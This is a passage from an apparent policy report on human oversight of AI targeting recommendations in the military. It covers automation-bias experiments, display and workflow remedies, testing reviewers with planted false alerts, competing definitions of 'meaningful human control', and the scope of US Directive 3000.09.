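Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation that puts more blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. It covers the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

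ARI, an American advocacy group, similarly argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service. It therefore wants systems certified before the military awards a contract. Certification would help, because training cannot give a crew information that the display lacks. But two services developed quite different habits with similar technology, so testing the product before purchase cannot replace testing the people who use it.

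### Changing what the reviewer sees

Warning people that the software makes mistakes is easy, but it seems to help little when they make a decision. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells, some with advice from a program. The program gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. People without the program misclassified those patterns 4% of the time. People with the program misclassified them 35% of the time if they had received no warning and 32% of the time if they had.

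The warning helped more after the researchers took the program away. People who had been warned then made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had used the program without a warning and 6% for people who had never used it. So the warning reduced the program's lasting effect on errors but did not eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says early experience strongly shapes later use, so training might do more if it let new users see the software fail.

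#### Asking for the person's view first

An analyst could also judge the picture of the truck before seeing the software's label. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first and treat the AI as a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears.

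But their own participants had answered before the robot spoke and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. Answering first may protect people only when they have good evidence for their view or can look again. Even so, answering first gives supervisors a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the label, so they can ask what changed if the answer went from "flour" to "rockets".

This approach takes time, and hiding the label is hard. If the software sends analysts only the pictures it has flagged, they know that it found something in each one. A headquarters could mix in unflagged pictures, but adding one for every flagged picture would double the work.

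#### Showing contrary evidence and the age of the data

In the Tomahawk experiment, some students chose the wrong missile even though they had intelligence that contradicted the program's ranking. Contrary evidence should therefore appear beside the claim it contradicts. Next to "rocket depot", for example, the screen could show "last confirmed ten years ago" and a recent picture of delivery vans.

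None of these studies tested such a display in a targeting cell, and showing too much could make matters worse. In 2009, an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after its pilots failed to recognise a stall. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that a flurry of alerts had made it very hard for the pilots to see what was happening. A targeting display might work better if it showed the strongest contrary evidence instead of listing every doubt.

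After their experiment with pilots, Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should describe the situation without telling people what to do. The Tomahawk designers achieved a similar effect by dropping the ranking. But people work more slowly without such advice, as the students did without the ranking. The delay may be acceptable when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but not when a missile will hit a ship in a minute.

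#### Making every choice equally easy

A screen could show "investigate", "drop" and "strike" buttons of the same size, require the same number of clicks for each, and select none in advance. None of the experiments above compared such a screen with one that makes striking easier.

Giving each choice an equal button would not correct a false belief. Participants in the simulated drone strikes could withdraw as well as fire, but they still tended to follow the robot. The change is easy to make, but it could lead hesitant staff to choose "investigate" for everything. If 100 requests then wait for one aircraft's camera, someone still has to decide which trucks to look at. Requiring a short written reason for each choice, including "drop", would discourage staff from picking one just to clear the screen.

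### Changing how the work moves

#### Blocking progress when confidence is low

In the design by Lowrance and colleagues, a controller can hold a detection until a person verifies it. The controller decides whether to do this based on the software's confidence and a dial that records how much risk the commander will accept. People must check every stage when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, but only the last stage when both are high.

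The designers want to avoid a queue of detections waiting to be checked. Suppose 500 detections arrive in an hour, the software holds back a fifth of them, and each one held back takes three minutes to check. Those 100 checks would keep five analysts busy for the full hour. If the commander became more cautious and the software held back half, the headquarters would need 12 or 13 analysts.

The block cannot catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. The Air Force program, for example, was 90% confident but right about 25% of the time. The block also can't catch missed targets, because there is no detection to hold back. To find those, Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check raw imagery without cues from the software.

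Their design is a proposal, and they call for experiments with it. A commander under pressure to strike more targets could also get around the block by turning up the risk dial. A headquarters could require a second officer to agree to the change, and record the reason.

#### A second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer approves 15% of false alerts. If a second reviewer has the same error rate but makes unrelated mistakes, about 2% of false alerts will get past both (0.15 × 0.15). But if the second reviewer can see the first one's approval and repeats it half the time, nearly 9% will get past both. The system should therefore hide the first decision until the second reviewer has made one.

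A blurred picture may still fool both reviewers. Several people on the USS Vincennes could help identify the aircraft, but they all feared an attack. A second reviewer would be more independent if they worked in another room and didn't know what the first team expected to find.

A second review roughly doubles the staff time and wrongly rejects more real targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of rocket carriers and both must approve, together they will reject 19%. A commander could reserve the second review for strikes near civilians or cases that rest on a single source.

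#### Limits on cases per hour

A limit of 20 cases an hour would give each reviewer an average of three minutes per case. An Israeli officer described 20-second reviews, a pace of 180 cases an hour. Under the limit, reviewing 1,000 alerts would take 50 hours of work instead of less than six, so a commander would need about nine times as many reviewers to maintain the same output.

In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed a missile-planning experiment to test the hypothesis that people rely more on automation when time is short. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched to the AI's answer three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid part of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause. Neither experiment shows how many cases a person can safely handle per hour.

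A limit can't make reviewers use the time well, either, because they could still approve the truck after 20 seconds and wait for the next case. But it would remove the reward for rushing, and a commander who wanted more targets would have to find more reviewers or openly change the rule. The limit would need an exception for incoming fire, and someone outside the targeting team should check how often commanders use that exception.

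### Testing the human check with planted errors

An armed force could measure how well its staff catch the software's mistakes by planting false alerts among genuine ones in exercises. If reviewers approved 30 of 200 planted alerts, the miss rate would be 15%.

Another 200 alerts would probably give a slightly different result, so the force should report a range as well. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

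[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, 0.15, *n* is the number of planted alerts, 200, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Smaller tests with the same observed rate give much wider intervals.

| False alerts planted | Approved | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
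| 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 13% to 17% |

In the earlier example, the software flagged 490 harmless vehicles. Reviewers with a 15% miss rate would approve about 74 of them, though given the interval from 200 planted alerts, anywhere from about 50 to 100 is plausible.

The formula treats every alert as an independent test, but some reviewers are more careful than others, so one reviewer's results tend to be similar. If ten reviewers each see 20 planted alerts, and the correlation within each reviewer's results is a modest 0.1, the 200 alerts provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 8% to 25%. Testing more reviewers would therefore narrow the interval more than giving the same ten more alerts.

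#### Why an approval log is not enough

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A log of those approvals doesn't demonstrate control either, as two imaginary headquarters illustrate. Each reviews 1,000 alerts, approves 900 and rejects 100.

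| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts | 900, all approved | 700, all approved |
| False alerts | 100, all rejected | 300, of which 200 approved |
| What the log shows | 900 approved, 100 rejected | 900 approved, 100 rejected |
| Miss rate | 0% | 67% |

The logs are identical because they record what people decided, not whether they were right. A longer average review time would not show that reviewers catch errors, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes reading an outdated file. A high rejection rate would not show it either, because the software might be producing more false alerts. In a planted test, the examiners know the correct answer before the reviewer sees the alert, so they can tell whether the reviewer's decision was right.

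#### Making the test fair

The planted alerts should resemble real systems' mistakes, such as an outdated database entry, a truck that looks like a launcher, or a person with the same name as a militant. Some should have high confidence scores. If every false alert is a blurred picture with a low score, reviewers can pass without learning to question a convincing alert.

The test also needs alerts that the examiners know to be genuine. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If reviewers turned down 40 of 200 genuine alerts, they would have a 20% false rejection rate, which would show the share of genuine alerts lost to under-reliance. To test for errors of omission, examiners could remove the software's box from a known target and see whether anyone finds the target.

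Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the measured miss rate may be too low. Spreading the planted alerts over long exercises, without telling reviewers which days include them, would reduce that problem. The exercise must have no connection to live weapons, and staff must remove every planted alert from the database afterwards.

The same method could show whether a remedy works. Each reviewer could use both the ordinary display and one that asks for their own view first, in random order, with 200 false alerts for each display. A drop in approvals of false alerts from 30 to 24 could easily be luck, but a drop from 30 to 16 would be much harder to explain that way. Commanders could then weigh the improvement against the extra minutes the new display took.

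## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

A headquarters can plant false alerts to measure how many its staff catch, but it needs a standard to judge how many they should catch. The best-known name for that standard is "meaningful human control", which broadly means that people should keep real control over the use of force, not just a formal role in it. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have disagreed about the rest of its meaning since 2013.

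### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A minister had promised that the operation of weapons would always be "under human control". But the defence ministry's own doctrine described moving from an aircraft that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and suggested that such firing could be legal. The minister's promise ruled out very little, because somebody sets at least a few limits on every weapon's mission.

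Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful" control, with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects, and why a person or system suggested this object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

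The group wanted this control "over individual attacks". One attack may include several objects, such as the truck and the warehouse beside it, but a weapon that moves on to another town would need a new human judgment. As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people often left out "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that it had become unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, some of its functions or each attack.

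The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* points out that the original paper also used the phrase in two ways, first for a duty to keep control and then for a test of which weapons to ban. The two are compatible but require different evidence. Inspectors could find that people are able to control a weapon, but staff in a hurried headquarters might still fail to control it.

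Three years later, Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out the reasoning behind the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control either. The second premise applies to an operator using decision-support software as much as to anyone supervising a robot.

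### How much does the person approving need to know?

Roff and Moyes list four elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability to a certain standard

All four are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes accept that governments will have to decide politically how much is enough.

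Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how people already use weapons. They imagine someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without meaningful control, because that person has not made an informed decision. Horowitz and Scharre therefore set three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that effective control is possible.

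Horowitz and Scharre reject anything much stricter. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have attacked without full awareness since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. They consider a fighter pilot to be in control even when the pilot has only seconds to decide and knows the enemy aircraft only from sensors. On their view, 20 seconds is not automatically too little time to decide.

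The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* questions what this adds, since the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather such information. Horowitz and Scharre can largely accept this objection because they describe one school of thought in which meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons lawfully, not an additional legal rule. The objection is a bigger problem for campaigners who want the phrase to add a new obligation.

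A harder problem is that existing practice may be a poor guide. Horowitz and Scharre's examples of meaningful control include supervised air-defence systems, which at least 30 countries had. But in a footnote they cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real case in which a weapon hit the wrong target and perhaps nobody was responsible. Their best answer is the third requirement, which a crew trained mostly by rote drill would fail. If so, one battery could be under meaningful control while an identical battery with a worse crew was not.

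### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, draw on the debate about free will in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow the idea that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to rescue a stranger does not meet the first condition. The cause lies in their own mind, but no reason, however strong, would get them to go outside. They apply the same idea to a larger process made up of people, software and weapons.

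Their first condition, tracking, is that the process must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. They define it by asking what would happen if the facts were different. For the truck, this means:

- if the truck were carrying flour, the process would treat it as harmless
- if the truck were carrying rockets, the process would treat it as a possible target

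Being right once isn't enough. They give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a detector that had learned to recognise warehouses instead of launchers could be right about this truck by luck.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software works with probabilities, so someone has to set a threshold for how reliably it must respond. That threshold for tracking should depend on how common real targets are. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5% of harmless vehicles, yet 73% of its flags were wrong because real targets were rare. For 95% of its flags to be right among the same 10,000 vehicles, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless vehicle in 1,000.

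The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. They need not be present when the weapon fires. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because they had decided to drink and drive.

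Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails this condition although nobody means any harm. The programmers know a machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. No single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. If the report about the 2019 analyst is right, something similar happened before the strike on the school in Minab, where one person knew that the building was a school and other people were responsible for deciding to attack it.

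The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. The commander, the designer and the legislators who wrote the rules may want different things, and even one person's reasons can conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper about AI agents, draws on later work by Santoni de Sio and a colleague that separates immediate reasons from more distant ones. A system may follow the immediate reasons and still fail the distant ones. If a commander asks for the fastest available weapon to protect a town, the software can find it and recommend a strike that kills the townspeople.

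Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people must settle whose reasons matter for each use, because this is a moral question that no definition can answer in advance. They also accept the uncomfortable result that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an opposing argument that a system must respond to the reasons that actually justify an action, not just to its user's motives. The original version seems better for assigning blame, since it keeps a deliberate war criminal responsible. A designer needs something closer to the opposing version, because a targeting program that carried out a criminal's wishes would be badly designed.

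Engineers also need more detail than the two conditions provide. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on developing AI systems, observed that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs in order to meet those conditions.

### Does the last person have to be the one in control?

The person who approves a strike at the end of a targeting chain may have very little to decide. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who talked to more than 50 people with experience of targeting, gives an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the Red Cross's law blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a target description, coordinates, a damage estimate and a recommendation to use a GPS-guided bomb. Commanders, intelligence staff and lawyers have already examined the target.

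The pilot flies to the area and never sees the compound. The bomb's computer displays a suggested release time, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. This is uncomfortably close to pressing a button when a light comes on, though such missions involve no advanced AI and air forces regard them as routine.

Ekelhof concludes that the right question may be whether the military organisation has meaningful control, not whether the pilot does. Control is distributed among those who set objectives, develop targets, estimate harm, choose weapons and impose restrictions. A rule that covered only the pilot and the bomb would miss most of the decisions that determine who is killed.

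This conflicts with Roff and Moyes's argument that the law requires human judgment on each attack, at the tactical level, and that orders from higher commanders can't substitute for it. Otherwise, armed forces could stretch the word "attack" until one approval covered a whole campaign. But a strict reading of this rule suggests that Ekelhof's bombing mission lacks meaningful control, because the people who judged the target worked at a higher level. Horowitz and Scharre would reject the rule for that reason, since they think no definition that excludes ordinary, uncontroversial strikes can succeed.

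The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. In a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the pair describes human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage war, and writes that the earliest version of the idea didn't require physical control of the weapon. Roff and Moyes also accept that different people will act at different points. They mainly insist that somebody must judge each attack while the information about it is still current.

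When control is distributed, each person may assume that someone else has checked, as the soldier and the pilot might in the Link 16 example. Ekelhof's view shows investigators where to look for control, but they still have to find out whether anyone exercised it. She allows for this, since she thinks meaningful human control could still be the threshold for acceptable behaviour, as long as people apply it to the whole organisation.

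### Would testing the system protect more people?

Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the Tomahawk study described earlier, is a professor of robotics and a former Navy fighter pilot. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she doubts that a human click protects many people. She describes how two American F-15s shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans had full control of the missiles, in the ordinary sense, but the fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. On a surveillance aircraft, one controller had given the helicopters permission to be there, but another, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

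Cummings instead proposes "meaningful human certification", with two layers. First, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it stays legitimate. She considers this advance choice of targets the most meaningful form of control. Second, engineers and the armed forces certify that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than a human would. In her view, a Tomahawk already meets that test for fixed, well-mapped buildings, but no system using machine learning met it for moving targets in 2019. Detectors have improved since then, so her technical assessment is dated, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

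War on the Rocks published a similar argument that adding a person sometimes makes a system work worse, such as a ship's defences against fast missiles, and that an illusion of control can distract people from better safeguards.

Cummings herself acknowledges that nobody knows how to certify software for situations it hasn't met. Even familiar situations require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless vehicle in 1,000, testers would have to show it about 3,000 harmless vehicles without a single false flag. They would then have to repeat the test for fog, snow and a different country's trucks. Cummings argues that this burden should fall on manufacturers and the forces that buy from them, and that the United States should stop protecting manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

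Certifying the weapon wouldn't prevent a mistake in the first layer. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a flawed review had led planners to mistake it for a Yugoslav supply warehouse. The guided bomb hit the location people had chosen, and the missile that hit the school in Minab apparently did too. Cummings's proposal therefore still depends on careful human judgment, but she moves most of it from the final approval of a strike to the choice of target.

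### What air defence has already made normal

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that armed forces have been settling the meaning of "meaningful human control" in practice, without announcing it. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems involved in shooting down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that control had become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often can't deliberate because the systems are fast and complicated, and people have come to accept less and less as "control" as machines have taken over more tasks.

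The people who once operated these systems now mostly supervise them. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains that they may have nothing useful to do for long periods and must then act within seconds. With the French Crotale missile system, for example, an operator has limited time to override the sensor that the software has selected. At least 89 states operate air-defence systems, so many crews have come to see this role as normal.

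Bode and Watts want international law to require three things at the moment of use. The operator must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They add that operators should be able to abort the attack. Control at earlier stages, such as design, also matters, but they regard the interaction between operator and machine as decisive.

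Bode and Watts's accident cases can't show how often human control fails, because they chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. But their main claim doesn't depend on how often it fails, because it concerns what armed forces have come to accept. The USS Vincennes case only partly fits their argument. The crew didn't trust their system too much, since they overrode correct information from it. They did misunderstand the situation, however, and so failed to meet the second of Bode and Watts's conditions.

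A commander could answer that a ship under missile attack has no time for scrutiny, and that demanding it would kill the crew. Bode and Watts concede that people can control such decisions only to a limited extent, and that training cannot solve every problem. These constraints make air defence a bad model for less urgent targeting.

### One approval in 20 seconds

Suppose a distant team has spent months preparing a file on the warehouse, and the software now ranks a strike on it first. The operator, who in this case also has the authority to approve strikes, sees the label "rocket depot", the ranking and a damage estimate. The evidence is in the file, but the operator approves the strike after 20 seconds without opening it.

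None of these writers discussed this example, so the answers in the table are inferences from their conditions.

| Account | Is this meaningful human control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably not | The operator takes a positive action, but doesn't know why the warehouse is a target or what is near it now |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Possibly | Operators may rely on other people's work, if they know enough to judge that the strike is lawful and have the training to refuse |
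| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The approval alone doesn't settle it | New facts must be able to change the recommendation, and someone must both understand the system and accept responsibility |
| Ekelhof | Possibly, by the organisation | The months of preparation count, if staff validated the target properly |
| Cummings | Yes, if the certification was sound | People made the important choice when they certified the target, and the final click adds little |
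| Bode and Watts | No | The operator has no real chance to scrutinise the recommendation |

The answers differ mainly because Bode and Watts focus on the 20 seconds, while Cummings and Ekelhof give more weight to the months before.

Giving the operator 20 minutes would change few of the answers if the file stayed closed. Opening the file would help much more, because the operator could then see the evidence, its date and any doubts. That would meet much of what Roff and Moyes ask for and give Horowitz and Scharre's operator a basis for relying on the team.

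The answers differ less if the team's evidence turns out to be ten years old and nobody has checked it since. Nearly all of these writers would then have grounds to deny that anyone was in control. Cummings might still say that people had control and exercised it badly, since she writes that the line of accountability for the embassy bombing was "quite clear", but she wouldn't consider the certification sound. A force that wanted to satisfy most of these theories could therefore start by requiring that someone with the authority to stop the strike has seen recent evidence for it.

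### Investigating and handing off

If the top-ranked option is to investigate, a 20-second approval is much easier to defend. Roff and Moyes tie their requirement to attacks, and moving a camera is not an attack. Bode and Watts's demand for scrutiny would also be less urgent, since people could scrutinize the result of the investigation before anyone fired. Ekelhof would still treat the choice as part of distributed control, because decisions about where to look determine which targets reach a commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test would apply to the question the operator asks. If the camera crew looks only for rockets and has no way to report flour, the investigation can't respond to one of the facts that matter most.

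A handoff can make tracing fail by separating knowledge from responsibility. In the earlier example, where "27%" becomes "hostile" on the way to the aircraft, the operator knows how weak the evidence is and the crew accept responsibility for the attack, but no single person does both. For Horowitz and Scharre, the crew become responsible for releasing the weapon, while the sender remains responsible for the information. That works only if the crew receive enough information to make their own decision. Under Cummings's approach, testers could check whether the software that passes on the target also passes on the uncertainty about it.

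The Uruzgan strike shows how distributed control can fail during a handoff. The screeners, the lawyer and the ground commander each held part of the control Ekelhof describes. Together they knew enough to hold fire, but the screeners' and the lawyer's doubts about the threat never reached the commander.

### Did it help to leave the phrase vague?

The phrase "meaningful human control" was already popular by 2014, when governments first discussed autonomous weapons together in Geneva. Crootof (2016) argues in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that it won broad support without any agreement on what it requires. She imagines three states that all endorse it. One requires informed human approval of every action a weapon takes. Another requires only that a person can veto the weapon's actions. The third considers programming the weapon to be sufficient control.

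Crootof thinks this vagueness may be a strength. States often agree on a principle first and work out its content later, and a flexible rule can cover technology that nobody has invented yet. She compares meaningful human control with the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which clearly forbids some weapons and leaves room for honest disagreement about others.

Her own example also shows that a general principle may not settle a dispute over a particular weapon. Campaigners argued that this ban already covered anti-personnel landmines, but the United States replied that mines which switch themselves off were lawful. Banning the mines outright took a separate treaty, which the United States has not joined.

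To limit the vagueness, Crootof proposes that no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. For example, a commander might have to choose between a precision-guided weapon and a bomber whose pilot stays closer to the action. If a strict requirement for human control ruled out the precision-guided weapon, more civilians could die. This limit is sensible, but it only rules out harmful interpretations, and a commander couldn't use it to decide whether 20 seconds with a closed file is enough.

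Vagueness probably did help bring governments into the same talks, but it is much less useful to an officer writing procedures for a headquarters, or to a government buying software. Two countries could both publicly promise meaningful human control, yet one could allow the approval in the example while the other forbade it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a review of official statements and research from 2013 to 2021, likewise found that the phrase's lack of clarity makes it less useful for making law.

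If Bode and Watts are right, crews and manufacturers are defining "meaningful human control" through their daily work while diplomats are still discussing it. By the time governments agree on a definition, they may find it hard to ask for more control than their own forces already exercise.

### From weapons to software that recommends

Most of this debate began with weapons that could fire without a person. Bode's policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, extends her study from air defence to decision-support systems because armed forces also seem to be using more AI in the decisions that lead up to an attack. People still authorise the attacks, she writes, but the speed and complexity of the work reduce the quality of their control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, puts software that offers options at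 the lower end of a scale of automation, and similarly warns that human oversight of military AI may be "more formal than meaningful" under time pressure.

*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command and control, applies Boutin and Woodcock's checklist for meaningful human control to command posts. The checklist says people should understand how a system works, be able to monitor its reliability, and define its objectives, targets and restrictions. They should also write explicit rules for its use and keep room for their own legal judgment. The paper concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control. This conclusion is about how armies work today, so it is weak evidence about a headquarters where software proposes hundreds of targets a day.

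One could object that this applies the phrase too broadly. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system can't attack without a person, so people already have the control that campaigners first asked for. A standard that covered everything that influences a strike would also cover maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts. A commander could never show that all of these were under meaningful control, and the phrase would no longer distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

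*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) responds to a related worry by proposing the word "command" instead of "control". It defines control as an operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene, and points out that a chain of decisions comes before anyone deploys a weapon. This fits how headquarters work and is close to Ekelhof's view. But "command" is at least as easy to claim as "control", since a general who approves a list of 1,000 targets is in command even if nobody has looked at some of them.

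The extension also has some basis in earlier work. In 2013 Article 36 already wanted operators to know why an object had been "suggested as a target", and Roff and Moyes's second premise concerns a person who obeys a computer. Both points would apply to an operator who accepts the top item on a list, even though they are free to refuse it.

The worry about maps and spreadsheets is fair, but the standard could address it by covering only software whose output largely determines who or what gets attacked. In the truck example, that would include the detector, the program that ranks a strike above another look, and the program that estimates damage, but not the one that schedules the aircraft's maintenance.

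## What do current rules require, and who answers for a wrongful strike?

Armed forces have written rules about human judgment and weapons, but most apply only to software that is part of a weapon. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive may not cover software that recommends a strike and then waits for a person to decide.

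### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, explains in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters wanted the directive to adapt to new technology. The loose wording helps with that, since a gun defending a ship from missiles leaves people much less time to decide than a bomb meant for a warehouse.

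Under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if it homes in on the truck beside the warehouse, or three trucks in a convoy, that the operator picked, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any truck of that model near the town. It would still be autonomous with an override button, because the directive also classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous.

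Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intend, and that it will stop or request instructions if it can't. Before fielding, they also check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

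Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need, but the general standard of human judgment still applies. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

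The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, as Horowitz has pointed out. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive "that a human operator has always been in the loop". If the directive did require this, the senior review would have little purpose, because it exists to approve autonomous weapons.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" and relies on a separate military dictionary to define "weapon system". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting operators to potential targets and ranking the targets they have selected. The same detector could therefore be covered when it is built into an armed aircraft but not when it runs on a headquarters computer. The Link 16 arrangement that Palantir described, in which an approved target goes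 straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, is harder to classify.

Even if the directive covered such software, it might do little to prevent a strike based on a wrong label. One of its main aims is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. At Minab, officers apparently intended to hit that building but were wrong about what it was. The definition could arguably still apply, because they did not intend to hit a school. But a review of how well a missile stays within its limits would not reveal an outdated database entry.

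Software that makes recommendations is still subject to other rules. The law of war applies to every strike, whatever tools the staff used. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also apply, because they cover more than weapons. They make personnel responsible for their use of AI and call for auditable methods and data sources.

Those principles depend on someone checking that projects follow them. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That is too few people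 to do much checking of software that has more than 100,000 users.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose bringing more software under the directive by defining an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. This would stop a developer from avoiding review by putting the decision in a headquarters computer instead of a drone. The definition would not cover Maven's recommender as long as a person approves each strike.

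The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would go further in that respect. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on the committee's work. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording covers planning software whether or not it is part of a weapon. But the bill does not describe that judgment, so a headquarters could still argue that 20 seconds is enough.

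### The 2026 strategy and the overdue revision

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Oliverio describes this as redesigning military workflows and operational concepts around what current AI can do. Such a redesign goes further than adding software to existing procedures, and it could remove useful checks along with wasteful steps.

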